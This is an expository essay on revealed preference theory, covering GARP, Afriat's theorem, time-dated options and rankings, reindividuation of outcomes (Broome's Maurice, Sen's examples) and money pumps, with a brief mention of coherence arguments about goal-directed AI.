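# Time-indexed revealed preferences and what inconsistent behaviour implies about an agent's goals

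## What revealed preference is and when choices count as inconsistent

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what an agent chose when other options were available. Economists have used the idea since the 1930s to study consumers without measuring their feelings, and philosophers have argued for almost as long about how much choices can show about the chooser. Choices are hardest to interpret when they seem to contradict each other. If a person chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Friday, she shows a preference reversal, which means choosing one option over another on one occasion and doing the opposite on a different occasion. A reversal raises the questions of whether the choices can be made consistent, in the sense that some sensible preference makes both of them best, and what they show about what she wants.

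An economist may find a ranking that fits both of a person's choices without knowing why the person made them. The person may also have had a good reason to switch between tea and coffee that no ranking of the two could express.

### From choices to a ranking

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938. Earlier economists had mostly explained choice by the pleasure people expected from it, which nobody knew how to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* recounts this history and Samuelson's plan to "start anew" by defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states.

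If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, her purchase reveals a preference for x over y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict, since she could have had y and kept some money. Let pₜ be the list of prices at observation t, xₜ the bundle she buys, and pₜ·y the cost of y at those prices (the sum of each quantity times its price). Then xₜ R y, a weak revealed preference, means pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·y, and xₜ P y, a strict one, means pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·y.

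Inferring a strict preference requires assuming that the shopper always has some use for a little more. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without some such assumption no record could fail any test, because a consumer who is indifferent among all bundles may choose anything. If the tea drinker does not care which drink she gets, choosing tea on Monday and coffee on Friday is not a conflict. Prices can rule out indifference. Suppose tea cost ten cents more than coffee on Monday, and coffee cost ten cents more than tea on Friday. She then paid extra for a different drink each day, and indifference cannot explain both choices.

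Three axioms define when choices conflict. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), if one choice reveals x preferred to a different bundle y, no other choice may reveal y preferred to x. Someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea satisfies WARP, because she never reverses her choice between any two drinks, even though her choices form a cycle. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such cycles with the strong axiom (SARP), under which no chain of revealed preferences among different bundles may lead back to its start.

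The strong axiom is in one respect too strict. Let both goods cost 1, and let a shopper buy (2, 4), meaning two units of the first good and four of the second, on one visit and (4, 2) on another. Each bundle costs 6, so each purchase reveals a weak preference over the other bundle and SARP fails, although a shopper who likes the two equally well could easily behave this way. The generalized axiom (GARP) lets such ties through. A record violates GARP only if it contains a chain

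x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K together with x_K P x₁,

that is, a circle with a strict preference somewhere on the way. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, builds the same allowance for ties into the weak axiom, and the difference does not matter for the record below, where every comparison is strict.

It is easy to see that a shopper who maximizes one increasing utility function must satisfy GARP. Along the chain her utility could never rise, and at the last link it would have to fall, so x₁ would have more utility than itself. The surprise is that the reverse also holds. Samuelson and Houthakker had worked as if the observer knew a consumer's whole demand function, what she would buy at every possible price, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, recount. Sydney Afriat asked in 1967 what follows from a finite list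 of purchases, which is all that anyone ever has. To rationalize a record is to supply a preference or utility function of a stated kind under which every observed choice was a best choice. By Afriat's theorem, these four conditions on a finite record of prices and purchases are equivalent:

1. Some preference rationalizes the record, and under that preference every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close by.
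2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above zero, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all observations s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the record.

One can read uₜ in the third condition as the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λₜ as what one more unit of income would have been worth to the shopper at that point. These numbers also define the utility function, whose value at any bundle x is the smallest of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all t. A computer can look for such numbers by linear programming, so the test takes little computation. Because the first condition implies the fourth, no finite record with ordinary prices can refute concavity (roughly, a taste for mixtures over extremes) without also refuting utility maximization altogether. This is odd, since concavity sounds like a substantial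 claim about a person.

### One record, worked through

A buyer faces two goods. At prices (1, 2) she takes the bundle (2, 4). Later, at prices (2, 1), she takes (4, 2).

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

Each time, she spends 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. Her first purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and her second reveals the opposite. These preferences form a two-step cycle, so her choices violate GARP and the weak and strong axioms. Afriat's inequalities also have no solution. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, and adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

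Neither purchase is a problem on its own, since a buyer may like the second good enough to buy plenty of it at double the price. The two purchases conflict because she favours whichever good is more expensive at the time. Had she bought (6, 2) at the first prices and (2, 6) at the second, each bundle would again have cost 10, but the other would have cost 14, more than she could spend. Her choices would then have shown no preference between the two bundles in either direction, so they would count as consistent.

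GARP is a yes-or-no test, and real spending data often fail it. Afriat later proposed measuring how much slack a record needs before it passes. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence for xₜ over y only if y would have cost at most e times what the buyer spent. Lowering e first removes the comparisons in which y would have cost almost as much as the buyer spent. Afriat's efficiency index is the highest e at which no forbidden circle remains (strictly, the least upper bound of the values that work). In this record the comparison is always between 8 and 10e. For any e above 0.8, 8 is less than 10e, so both preferences are strict and the circle remains. At 0.8 the two sides are equal, so both preferences become weak, GARP allows the circle, and the index is 0.8.

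*Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian 1990) interprets the shortfall, 1 minus the index, as the share of income that the theory must let the consumer waste at each observation. For example, suppose the buyer's utility is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a and b are the quantities of the two goods. Both of her bundles then have utility 8. She could have had the same utility from 8/3 units of each good, which would have cost 8 under either set of prices, but she spent 10 both times. Other utility functions may imply more waste, and the index reflects the one that implies the least.

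Varian computed this index for 38 long-term patients at a New York State hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes and candy while experimenters halved and doubled the prices over seven weeks. Nine of the patients violated GARP. Eight of those nine had an index between 0.91 and 0.99, and the ninth had 0.81. The two-bundle buyer, at 0.8, is slightly less consistent than the least consistent patient.

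Varian objects that a single index for a whole record does not identify the purchases at fault. In this example nothing could, because the two purchases are mirror images of each other, and an allowance of just over 20 per cent on either one alone would also break the circle. The index also does not separate causes. A buyer with fixed tastes who shops carelessly can leave exactly the same record, with the same 0.8, as a buyer whose tastes reversed between the two visits.

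The second buyer's case shows that the calculation depends on an unstated assumption that one preference lies behind every observation. In Afriat's theorem, the prices and bundles are dated, but the utility function is not. If each observation could have its own preference, no violation would be possible, because a single purchase cannot form a circle with itself. The record therefore refutes the joint claim that the buyer was maximizing an increasing utility function and that the function was the same both times. (This also assumes that (2, 4) was the same option on both visits.) Someone who wants to maintain that the buyer was maximizing can remove the violation by attaching dates to the preference or to the options.

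### What a preference is for

Even if the buyer's ranking really did change, her goals in life may not have. Economists usually define preferences over goods, but people mostly want goods for what they can do with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how someone ranks a batch of wood against a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

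A terminal goal, or fundamental preference, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental, or derived, preference is one she holds because of a terminal goal together with her beliefs and circumstances. Suppose she prefers wood to bricks because she wants to make a fire and keep warm. Keeping warm may be a terminal goal, or close to one, but her preference for wood is instrumental and would vanish if she learned that the wood was too wet to burn. One way to find the boundary is to keep asking why she wants something until she can only say that she likes it. A preference can also be both kinds at once. For example, many people drink coffee to stay awake but would drink it even if it didn't have that effect.

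Standard decision theory separates an agent's goals from her beliefs. It assigns utilities U to outcomes and probabilities P to the possible states of the world, then ranks each act by its expected utility, the sum over states s of P(s) × U(outcome of the act in s). A ranking of acts can therefore flip because U changed or because P did. Only a change in terminal goals, represented by U, is a preference change in the strict sense. When the flip comes from new beliefs or circumstances, the person may simply have changed her means to the same goal. Choices alone don't distinguish the two cases. On Friday the tea drinker may have lost her taste for tea, or she may have slept badly and wanted the stronger drink.

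### Summary of behaviour or state of mind

When we attribute goals to an agent, we assume that something lies behind its choices, an assumption Samuelson set out to avoid. "Preference" has two meanings in this literature.

On the behavioural reading, a preference is a summary of what an agent does. "She prefers tea to coffee" means that she takes tea when both are available. The main argument for this reading is that observers can check what she bought and what it cost but cannot inspect her wants, and a theory of demand needs only the purchases. The reading also applies to agents that may have no mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the examples of machines, plants and institutions, whose behaviour may still fit a ranking.

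On the mental reading, a preference is a state of mind that compares two things and, when conditions allow, causes the choice between them. The main argument for this reading is that preferences are supposed to explain choices. People say that she took the tea because she prefers it, which would explain nothing if preferring tea were the same as taking it. People can also have preferences that no choice could display, such as preferring to win one lottery prize rather than another when nobody will ever let them choose which one they win.

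A defender of the behavioural reading can reply that a good summary is still useful, since a ranking that fits twenty purchases restricts what the buyer can consistently do on the twenty-first. That is fair when the recorded choices are consistent, but the summary is much less useful when they are not. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a guest stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is to go home. On his next visit the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves. He chose tea over going home on the first visit and did the reverse on the second, though both options were available each time, so his choices violate the weak axiom. On the behavioural reading, we can only record the violation. If we credit the guest with beliefs and wants, we can see that he learned something about his friend from the offer, and that he may have wanted the same sort of evening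 all along.

Economists have mostly not followed Samuelson in eliminating the mind, and he may have changed his own view later, but his tests can be used without his behaviourism. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad programme that holds several quite different theories. The behavioural reading is enough to test whether a record can be made consistent, because GARP and Afriat's index use only prices and quantities. Finding out what the person wants requires the mental reading, because if a preference is only a summary of choices, a buyer whose choices no single ranking can summarize has no such preference to find.

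## Two ways of adding dates to preferences

The tea drinker's choices conflict only if she compared the same two things both times and ranked them by the same preference. An observer can use dates to argue that the things she compared were different or that her preference had changed.

An agent chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Friday. One way to add dates is to attach them to the options. A dated option is an option together with the time at which the agent receives it, so her choices involve four different options, and both choices can be best under a single lasting ranking. The other way is to date the ranking. The options are then still just tea and coffee, but she has a separate ranking, called a dated ranking, for each date on which she decides. Monday's ranking puts tea first and Friday's puts coffee first.

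The two accounts imply different things about her, though both can be described by saying that her preferences "depend on the time". If she has one lasting ranking of dated drinks, then on Monday she already preferred coffee for Friday. If she has a dated ranking for each day, Monday's ranking may have put tea first for the whole week, and Friday's put coffee first. Her two choices fit both accounts, because nobody asked her on Monday what she wanted for Friday.

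### Why one choice per date is always consistent

In a cycle of revealed preferences, the agent chooses every option on one occasion and passes it over on another. If the options are dated and she makes one choice per date, this can't happen, because a Monday drink is never on Friday's menu. Dating the rankings instead also avoids a cycle, because each ranking then has to fit only one choice.

One utility function works for every record of this kind:

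u(x, t) = 1 if the agent chose x at time t, and 0 otherwise.

What she took on each date has utility 1 and what she turned down that day has utility 0, so she always chose the best option. Here u is a single function of dated options. We get dated rankings by holding t fixed and treating each date's numbers as a separate utility function, uₜ(x). Combining these functions back into u is just as easy, which helps explain why people confuse the two repairs.

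However, nobody can write u down until she has chosen. It is not yet defined for next Monday's tea or coffee, so it cannot predict which she will order.

The two-bundle buyer, who took (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), needs a different function because Afriat's theorem concerns buyers who like having more. The function above would give (3, 5) a utility of 0 on the first visit, though it contains more of both goods than the bundle she bought. Her utility from a units of the first good and b of the second can instead be a + 2b on the first visit and 2a + b on the second, which is what the bundle costs at that day's prices. She spent 10 each time, so her bundle gave her a utility of 10, the most she could get for that money. The same method works for any purchase. It leaves her indifferent among all the bundles that cost 10, but utilities of ab⁴ on the first visit and a⁴b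 on the second would make (2, 4) and (4, 2) the only best choices.

Either pair of formulas removes the violation and raises the efficiency index from 0.8 to 1. The pair could describe a single lasting taste for the second good on the first visit and the first good on the second visit, or a change of taste between visits. The purchases fit both descriptions equally well.

Economists have usually been more suspicious of the second reading. Robert Michael and Gary Becker argued in 1973 that if preferences are allowed to change, economists can explain any observation as a change in preferences. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, replies that the same complaint applies to stable preferences. When behaviour changes, an economist can always add something else that changed at the same time to the utility function, and if she finds nothing, she can suppose that the factor was unobservable.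 His example is a person who buys more ice cream and fewer winter boots in July than in January, although prices and income are the same. We can say that the person's utility function changed or that it always included the season. Jacobs concludes that whether preferences are stable is strictly a matter of definition. That seems right for a record with one choice per date, but with richer records we can tell the two readings apart.

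### Conflicts that dates do not remove

Suppose an experimenter asks the tea drinker twice on Monday morning which drink she wants at noon, and will honour one of the answers at random. The first time she pays ten cents to have tea instead of coffee, and the second time she pays ten cents to have coffee instead of tea. Both answers concern the same dated options and belong to Monday's ranking, so neither repair removes the inconsistency. The function u would give both drinks a utility of 1 and treat them as tied, but if they were tied, she would not pay ten cents to have one instead of the other.

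Someone defending the agent's consistency could date her preferences by the minute, so that each choice had its own ranking. No set of choices could then count as inconsistent, so we have to fix how long a "date" lasts before looking at the choices.

Orders placed in advance can separate the two repairs. Suppose that on Monday she orders tea for Friday, and on Friday she pays a small fee to change the order to coffee. Let ≻ₛ be her strict preference at decision date s. Then

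(tea, Friday) ≻_Monday (coffee, Friday), but (coffee, Friday) ≻_Friday (tea, Friday).

The options here already have dates, and both lines compare the same options. No single lasting ranking of dated options can contain both comparisons. Her preferences therefore violate time consistency, which requires ranking the same dated options the same way whenever one is asked. We can still rationalize her choices by letting ≻_Monday and ≻_Friday differ, but then we concede that her ranking changed.

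Her ranking of drinks can change while her terminal goals stay the same, so the concession is a limited one. Some such reversals follow a regular pattern as the date approaches, which economists explain by how people discount delayed rewards.

### Utility over whole histories

Making the options larger avoids even this concession. Let an option be a whole history, containing everything the agent does and everything that happens to her. If h* is the history that took place, define U(h) = 1 when h is h* and 0 for every other history. Each of her choices was then best, since any other choice would have led to a history worth 0. Ordering tea on Monday and paying to switch on Friday is part of h*, and so is giving two opposite answers on one morning, so both conflicts disappear without any change in her ranking.

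If the café runs out of coffee on Friday and h* becomes impossible, this function assigns 0 to every remaining history, so she should be indifferent to whatever comes next. We can fix this by giving a history utility 1 if each act in it is the one she would have taken after the events before it, and 0 otherwise. The function then fits what she would have done in other circumstances as well as what she did.

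The construction matters in a dispute over how advanced AI systems will behave. Some writers argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out in its dealings with others, so capable systems will tend to become consistent and will then pursue goals. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview from the research group AI Impacts, notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, such as one that rates that history above all others. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also from AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. The creature would be consistent in this sense whatever it did, but it would be strange to say that it has a goal.

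The tea drinker is perfectly consistent only under a utility function in which tea and coffee have no importance of their own and all she wants is to do what she does.

### Counting the records that a hypothesis allows

We can measure how permissive a repair is by counting the records it would accept. Suppose someone chooses between A and B on ten dates, and each choice reveals a strict preference. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. A fixed ranking allows only two of them, all A or all B. If the ranking may switch at most once, the switch can fall in any of the nine gaps between dates and go in either direction, which adds 18 records for a total of 20. In general, the first choice and the places of the switches determine the record, so at most k switches allow 2 × [C(9, 0) + C(9, 1) + … + C(9, k)] records, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to place j switches in nine gaps.

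| Switches allowed | Records that fit | Share of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.2% |
| At most one | 20 | 2% |
| At most two | 92 | 9% |
| At most four | 512 | 50% |
| Any number (a free ranking per date) | 1,024 | 100% |

The share is also the chance that choices made by coin toss would pass the test. If an agent's ten choices fit a single switch, that is decent evidence of some order in them, since coin tosses would fit one only about once in fifty tries. Fitting four switches is little or no evidence, because coin tosses do so half the time. The single-switch hypothesis gets stricter with more data, and over twenty dates it allows only 40 of more than a million possible records. A free ranking for each date allows every possible record, however long.

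The same arithmetic applies to dated options. If every date is a different label, assuming one lasting ranking of A and B with their dates allows all 1,024 possible records. If the only labels are summer and winter, and the ten dates include some of each, the same assumption allows only 4. Seasonal labels also let us predict the choice next summer, which calendar dates do not. We can therefore reasonably explain the choices of Jacobs's ice-cream buyer, as long as the season is the only thing we add.

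An alternative is to count rankings instead of switches. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) study a person who chooses once from every possible menu drawn from N options. Any pattern of choices can be explained if each menu may have its own ranking, so they propose finding the smallest number of rankings that explains the pattern. An explanation is less meaningful the more rankings it needs. No pattern needs more than N − 1, and almost all patterns need that many as N grows, so an explanation with only two or three rankings is significant when N is large.

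That count works poorly for a dated record, in which the same menu recurs. Two rankings, one with A on top and one with B on top, can explain all 1,024 records if the agent may switch freely between them. To rule out any record, the hypothesis must limit how often she switches or include a rule for when she does.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude, and one of their results shows why. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows one simple rule, but with eight slices, reproducing his choices takes three rankings. Someone who saw only the number three might think he kept changing his mind.

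### Tests that use the order of choices

Ferreira and Gravel (2017), in *Choice with Time*, look for hypotheses between a ranking that never changes and one that can change freely. Their data list a menu for each date and the one option the agent chose from it. The same menu can appear again later, and the agent may then choose differently. They assume strict rankings, so choosing one option over another always counts as a strict preference.

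For a fixed ranking, their axiom amounts to the strong axiom read forwards in time. After a chain of choices reveals x preferred to y, the agent may not choose y when x is available. The dates are irrelevant here because a ranking that fits a set of choices fits them in any order. The order matters once the theory includes an assumption about how the agent changes.

**Changing preferences.** In this model the agent follows one ranking up to some date that the observer does not know, and another from then on. Suppose a diner choosing between meat and vegetables picks meat, then vegetables, then meat. Her ranking must have changed twice, so she does not fit the model. A diner who picks meat, meat and then vegetables fits it, since she may have become a vegetarian. A test that ignores dates could not tell these diners apart, because each chose meat twice and vegetables once.

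The axiom requires that if the choices up to some date violate the fixed-ranking axiom, the choices from that date onward satisfy it. To test this, one reads the record from the start until a single ranking no longer fits, begins a new ranking there, and checks whether the new one fits the rest of the record. The preferences may have changed earlier, if the choices just before the break did not involve the options whose order changed. Refuting a single change takes at least three choices, so the two-bundle buyer, whose record has only two dates, cannot fail this test.

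**Learning by trial and error.** Here the agent has one lasting ranking but has to discover it by trying things. Each choice must be either something she has never chosen before or the best of the available options that she has already tried. Only choices between tried options count as evidence of what she prefers. Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, illustrate this with a traveller who is new to Indian food and makes the same four choices in two different orders:

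| Menu | Her choice | Meal, first order | Meal, second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl, paneer, dosa | Paneer | 1 | 3 |
| Dahl, paneer | Dahl | 2 | 4 |
| Paneer, dosa | Paneer | 3 | 1 |
| Dahl, dosa | Dahl | 4 | 2 |

She picks paneer over dahl from one menu and dahl over paneer from another, so no fixed ranking fits her choices in either order. In the first order, the conflict comes at meals 1 and 2, while she is still finding out what the dishes taste like, so the model allows it. In the second order, she has tried both dishes by the end of meal 2, so learning can't explain why her choices at meals 3 and 4 conflict, and the model rules out the record.

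With ten choices between A and B, this model allows 36 records, made up of the 20 that fit a single switch and 16 in which the agent tries the other option once and goes back. Five choices of A followed by five of B therefore pass both tests, and we cannot tell whether the agent's tastes changed or she tried B on the sixth date and found she liked it better.

In a stricter version in the 2024 article, the traveller has expectations about the dishes she has not tried, so she starts with a ranking of them. Two dishes may change places from one meal to the next only if she has just tried one of them for the first time. Her rankings are therefore dated, with one for each meal. Ferreira and Gravel prove that a record of choices fits this version if and only if a single lasting ranking fits the same record when dishes are labelled "tried" or "untried". The two repairs are then the same hypothesis,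 and choices can contradict it because the observer can see when a label changes.

For example, suppose she picks paneer, which she has tried, over untried dahl, then untried dahl over untried dosa, then untried dosa over paneer. The looser model allows this because she never chooses between two dishes she has tried. The stricter model rules it out because her choices form a cycle among the labelled dishes. The stricter model allows only 6 of the 1,024 records. If she sticks with A on the second date, she must prefer it to untried B, so she will never try B. If she moves to B, she has then tried both and must choose the same one every time after that.

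Ferreira and Gravel warn that the number of trials allowed for learning must stay small. They count an option as known after one trial, but a defender could say that the traveller needs five tastes or fifty, and assuming enough trials would excuse any record of choices. There is independent evidence that people learn in roughly this way. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, in *Preference Discovery*, model people who reverse their choices while they learn what they like, and who learn less about rare or expensive goods because trying them costs more. Their online experiment found the predicted learning and biases, along with additional error. In their model, preferences eventually settle, though not always on what the person would like best, so a consistent record may come from someone who stopped experimenting too soon.

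**Status quo bias.** In the third model of the 2017 paper, the agent either takes the best available option under a fixed ranking or repeats her previous choice. A repeated choice is therefore no evidence of her preferences, since it may be habit. Suppose a diner picks chicken over beef, then has beef on a day without chicken, and then picks beef when both are available. This is consistent with the model, because she may have repeated her previous choice. If she instead picks beef over chicken, then has beef again, and then picks chicken when beef is still available, her choices are inconsistent with it. Her first choice, made before she had any habit, reveals that she prefers beef, but her later switch reveals that she prefers chicken.

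If A and B are both available on all ten dates, an agent with status quo bias chooses either A every time or B every time, just as she would with a fixed ranking. She chooses her favourite on the first date, and the bias can only lead her to choose it again. The bias shows up when the menu changes and she has to choose something else for a while.

None of these tests covers a person who tries to control her own later choices. Ferreira and Gravel point out that a list of menus and choices lacks the information needed to test how people choose their future menus. If the tea drinker would pay on Monday to have coffee taken off Friday's menu, that would be good evidence that she expects her ranking to change and does not welcome it. An observer would have to offer her that option to find out.

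## When the same thing at two dates counts as two options

Attaching dates to options removes any conflict between choices made on different days, and it is often the right thing to do. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, mention a diner who chooses cold salad over hot soup in warm weather and the reverse in cold weather. Hardly anyone would call her inconsistent, since salad on a hot day and salad on a cold day are different things to eat. The tea drinker who wants tea on Monday and coffee on Friday may be like this diner, or she may be dithering. To tell which, we need a rule of individuation, a way to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same option.

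Philosophers have mostly looked for such a rule while arguing about transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People also use labels other than dates to escape this requirement, and those labels raise the same problem.

### How redescription empties transitivity

The philosopher John Broome invented a man called Maurice to show the problem. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Turning them down for Rome would not be cowardly, because visiting Rome is a cultured thing to do. His preferences are circular, though he has a sensible reason for each.

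Filipović (2024) explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that the usual repair is to split staying at home into two options. Maurice stays at home without being a coward when the alternative is Rome, and as a coward when the alternative is mountaineering. He most prefers staying at home without being a coward and least prefers staying at home as a coward, with Rome and mountaineering in between, so his preferences no longer form a circle.

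Broome's worry is that the same repair would work for anybody. We can set out his argument in four steps:

1. Preferences can violate transitivity only if the same option appears in more than one comparison.
2. Whenever an option appears in several comparisons, we can describe it more finely, as one option for each comparison.
3. After that, no option appears twice, so no circle is left.
4. Unless something limits how finely we may describe options, transitivity therefore forbids nothing.

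Maurice makes three comparisons among three options. Splitting each option by its alternative produces six options, such as home when the alternative is Rome and home when the alternative is mountaineering. Each of the six appears in exactly one comparison, and comparisons that share no options cannot contradict each other. Splitting options by calendar date has the same effect when there is one choice per date.

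Filipović's investor Herb is harder to excuse than Maurice. Herb wants only a high return, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. His preferences form a cycle, seemingly for no good reason. Yet if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options, his preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

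Broome aimed the argument at the moderate Humean view of rationality. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes Humeans as holding, after David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, with intransitive preferences as a standard example. If transitivity forbids nothing, they lose that example, and Broome thinks they must either accept any pattern of preferences as rational or stop being Humeans.

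### Whose concerns fix the options

According to Filipović, Broome's own rule is that two outcomes count as different options if some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other, and as the same option otherwise. We could instead count any two outcomes that differ at all as different options, but require people to be indifferent between them when no such difference exists, which has much the same effect. Maurice passes this test if staying at home really would be cowardly, since the cowardice makes that outcome worse.

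Under this rule, a different date is rarely enough by itself to make two options. It is rational to want coffee more after a bad night than after a good one, but it would be strange to care for its own sake whether one drinks it on the fifth of the month or the sixth. The passage of time can also add something to an outcome. Faria da Costa discusses hope, which some actions give us only because time passes. A lottery ticket gives a month of hope if the draw is next month, but only a few hours if it is tonight.

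Humeans object that Broome's rule prescribes what people should care about. If Herb minds owning Fiat shares when he could have had Volkswagen, Broome has to say that he is wrong to mind, and no requirement of consistency implies that. The rule is also hard to apply. In a variation that Filipović discusses, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to go and see some. That feeling should count if it makes staying at home a worse outcome, but this depends on whether the feeling is a good reason to tell the outcomes apart, which the rule was supposed to settle. And if Maurice's feeling counts, it is not obvious why Herb's hatred shouldn't.

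James Dreier, who writes in *Rational preference* that he finds strong attractions in Humeanism, tried to let the agent's own concerns determine the options. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes how this works. We ask Maurice whether he cares which alternative he is turning down when he stays at home. If he never noticed the circle in his preferences, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. If he does care, he should also be able to rank pairs that nobody could offer him. For example, he should prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. He can't face that choice, because the alternative to home would then be mountaineering. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself which he would like more.

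Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle as Maurice's for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Rome is therefore the option that needs splitting, and she has no reason to prefer home to the mountains, even in her imagination. She fails the test that Maurice passes, though her reasons are no worse than his. Dreier could answer by testing everyone on every imaginary comparison. But Maurice's six options make fifteen pairs, and he could face only three of those choices, so he would have to imagine the other twelve before he could call himself rational. Herb would probably pass as well, since according to Filipović he has no trouble preferring Fiat-offered-against-Renault to Volkswagen.

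Mamou argues that this dispute belongs outside decision theory, which starts from a description of the options that already contains everything the agent cares about. Maurice can list three options or four, but he can't claim that both lists are complete, and his preferences are intransitive only if the list of three is the complete one. Mamou would leave the choice of list to a separate theory of how to represent decisions. This approach stops people from switching descriptions whenever it suits them. But Filipović points out that it doesn't help with Herb, because an accurate list of what Herb cares about would include Fiat twice. Filipović instead proposes that we stop splitting options and accept that transitivity is required in some domains but not in others.

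One could also welcome the fact that splitting options can make any preferences transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Donald Davidson's view that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, just as it is part of what "longer" means, so we should try to interpret people as having transitive preferences. On this view, splitting Herb's Fiat is good interpretation. But if interpreters may split options as much as they like, they can never discover that anyone's preferences are intransitive, so calling them transitive is uninformative.

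The agent's concerns can still limit the options if we have evidence for them besides the choices they are supposed to excuse. If Maurice hates being a coward, we should see it elsewhere, for instance when he has to give a speech he dreads. Herb's hatred of Fiats that stand next to Volkswagens predicts nothing outside that one comparison. Herb could still be rational, since people can have very narrow concerns, but an observer has little reason to think he has this concern rather than that he is confused.

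### Why Sen thinks choices are not enough

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1993) argues more generally, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that judging whether choices are consistent requires something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He calls the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves "essentially confused".

In one of his examples, a dinner guest would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the basket. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, and let y and z be the two apples. She chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, which violates the weak axiom. Yet there is nothing odd about her, since on both occasions she likes apples and wants to behave decently.

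The guest who stayed for tea until his friend also offered him cocaine is Sen's example too, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain how he differs from the polite guest. We cannot describe what the polite guest cares about (not taking the last apple) without mentioning what else is in the basket. The tea guest cares about his friend's character, which doesn't depend on the menu, and he only uses the menu as information about it. They find the same pattern in an older example by Luce and Raiffa (1957). A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that frog's legs and snails are also available. He likes steak best, but he trusts only good restaurants to cook it, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails.

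All these cases have technical fixes. For the apples, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) add a list of pairs in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, each pairing a menu with an option that a norm forbids choosing from it. The chosen option must then be the best of those the norm allows. If the list contains ({x, y}, y), the norm forbade the guest to take the last apple, so her taking nothing does not reveal that she prefers nothing to an apple. A single ranking with apples above nothing then fits both choices.

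They handle the tea guest by separating what he chooses from what he gets. He likes tea in a drug-free house best, then going home, then tea in a house with cocaine, then cocaine. When his friend offers only tea, he doesn't know which sort of house he is in, so he accepts the risk and stays for tea. When his friend offers cocaine as well, he knows the house has cocaine and goes home. His ranking of these outcomes is the same in both cases.

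These repairs don't answer Sen, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue about their own version. In that version, taking an apple from one basket is the same option as taking it from another if the acts are alike in every respect that matters to the person's criteria. So we have to know about her manners before we can say which options are the same. We need the same kind of knowledge to write Bossert and Suzumura's list. Otherwise, someone could write the list after seeing the choices and forbid everything the agent didn't choose, and any record would pass.

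The same goes for dates. A calendar shows that Monday and Friday are different days, but not whether the difference matters to the tea drinker.

### Losing money on the way round

We might instead judge circular preferences by the money they can lose an agent. The philosopher Frank Ramsey observed in the 1920s that a cunning bettor could make a person with certain inconsistent attitudes lose money whatever happened. The version of this argument for intransitive preferences is called the money pump. Suppose an agent starts with A. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap whatever she has for something she prefers.

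| Trade | What she has afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | £0 |
| A for C | C | £1 |
| C for B | B | £2 |
| B for A | A | £3 |

She is back where she started but £3 poorer, and the dealer can begin again. As Rabinowicz describes such arguments, the exploiter doesn't need to know anything the agent doesn't.

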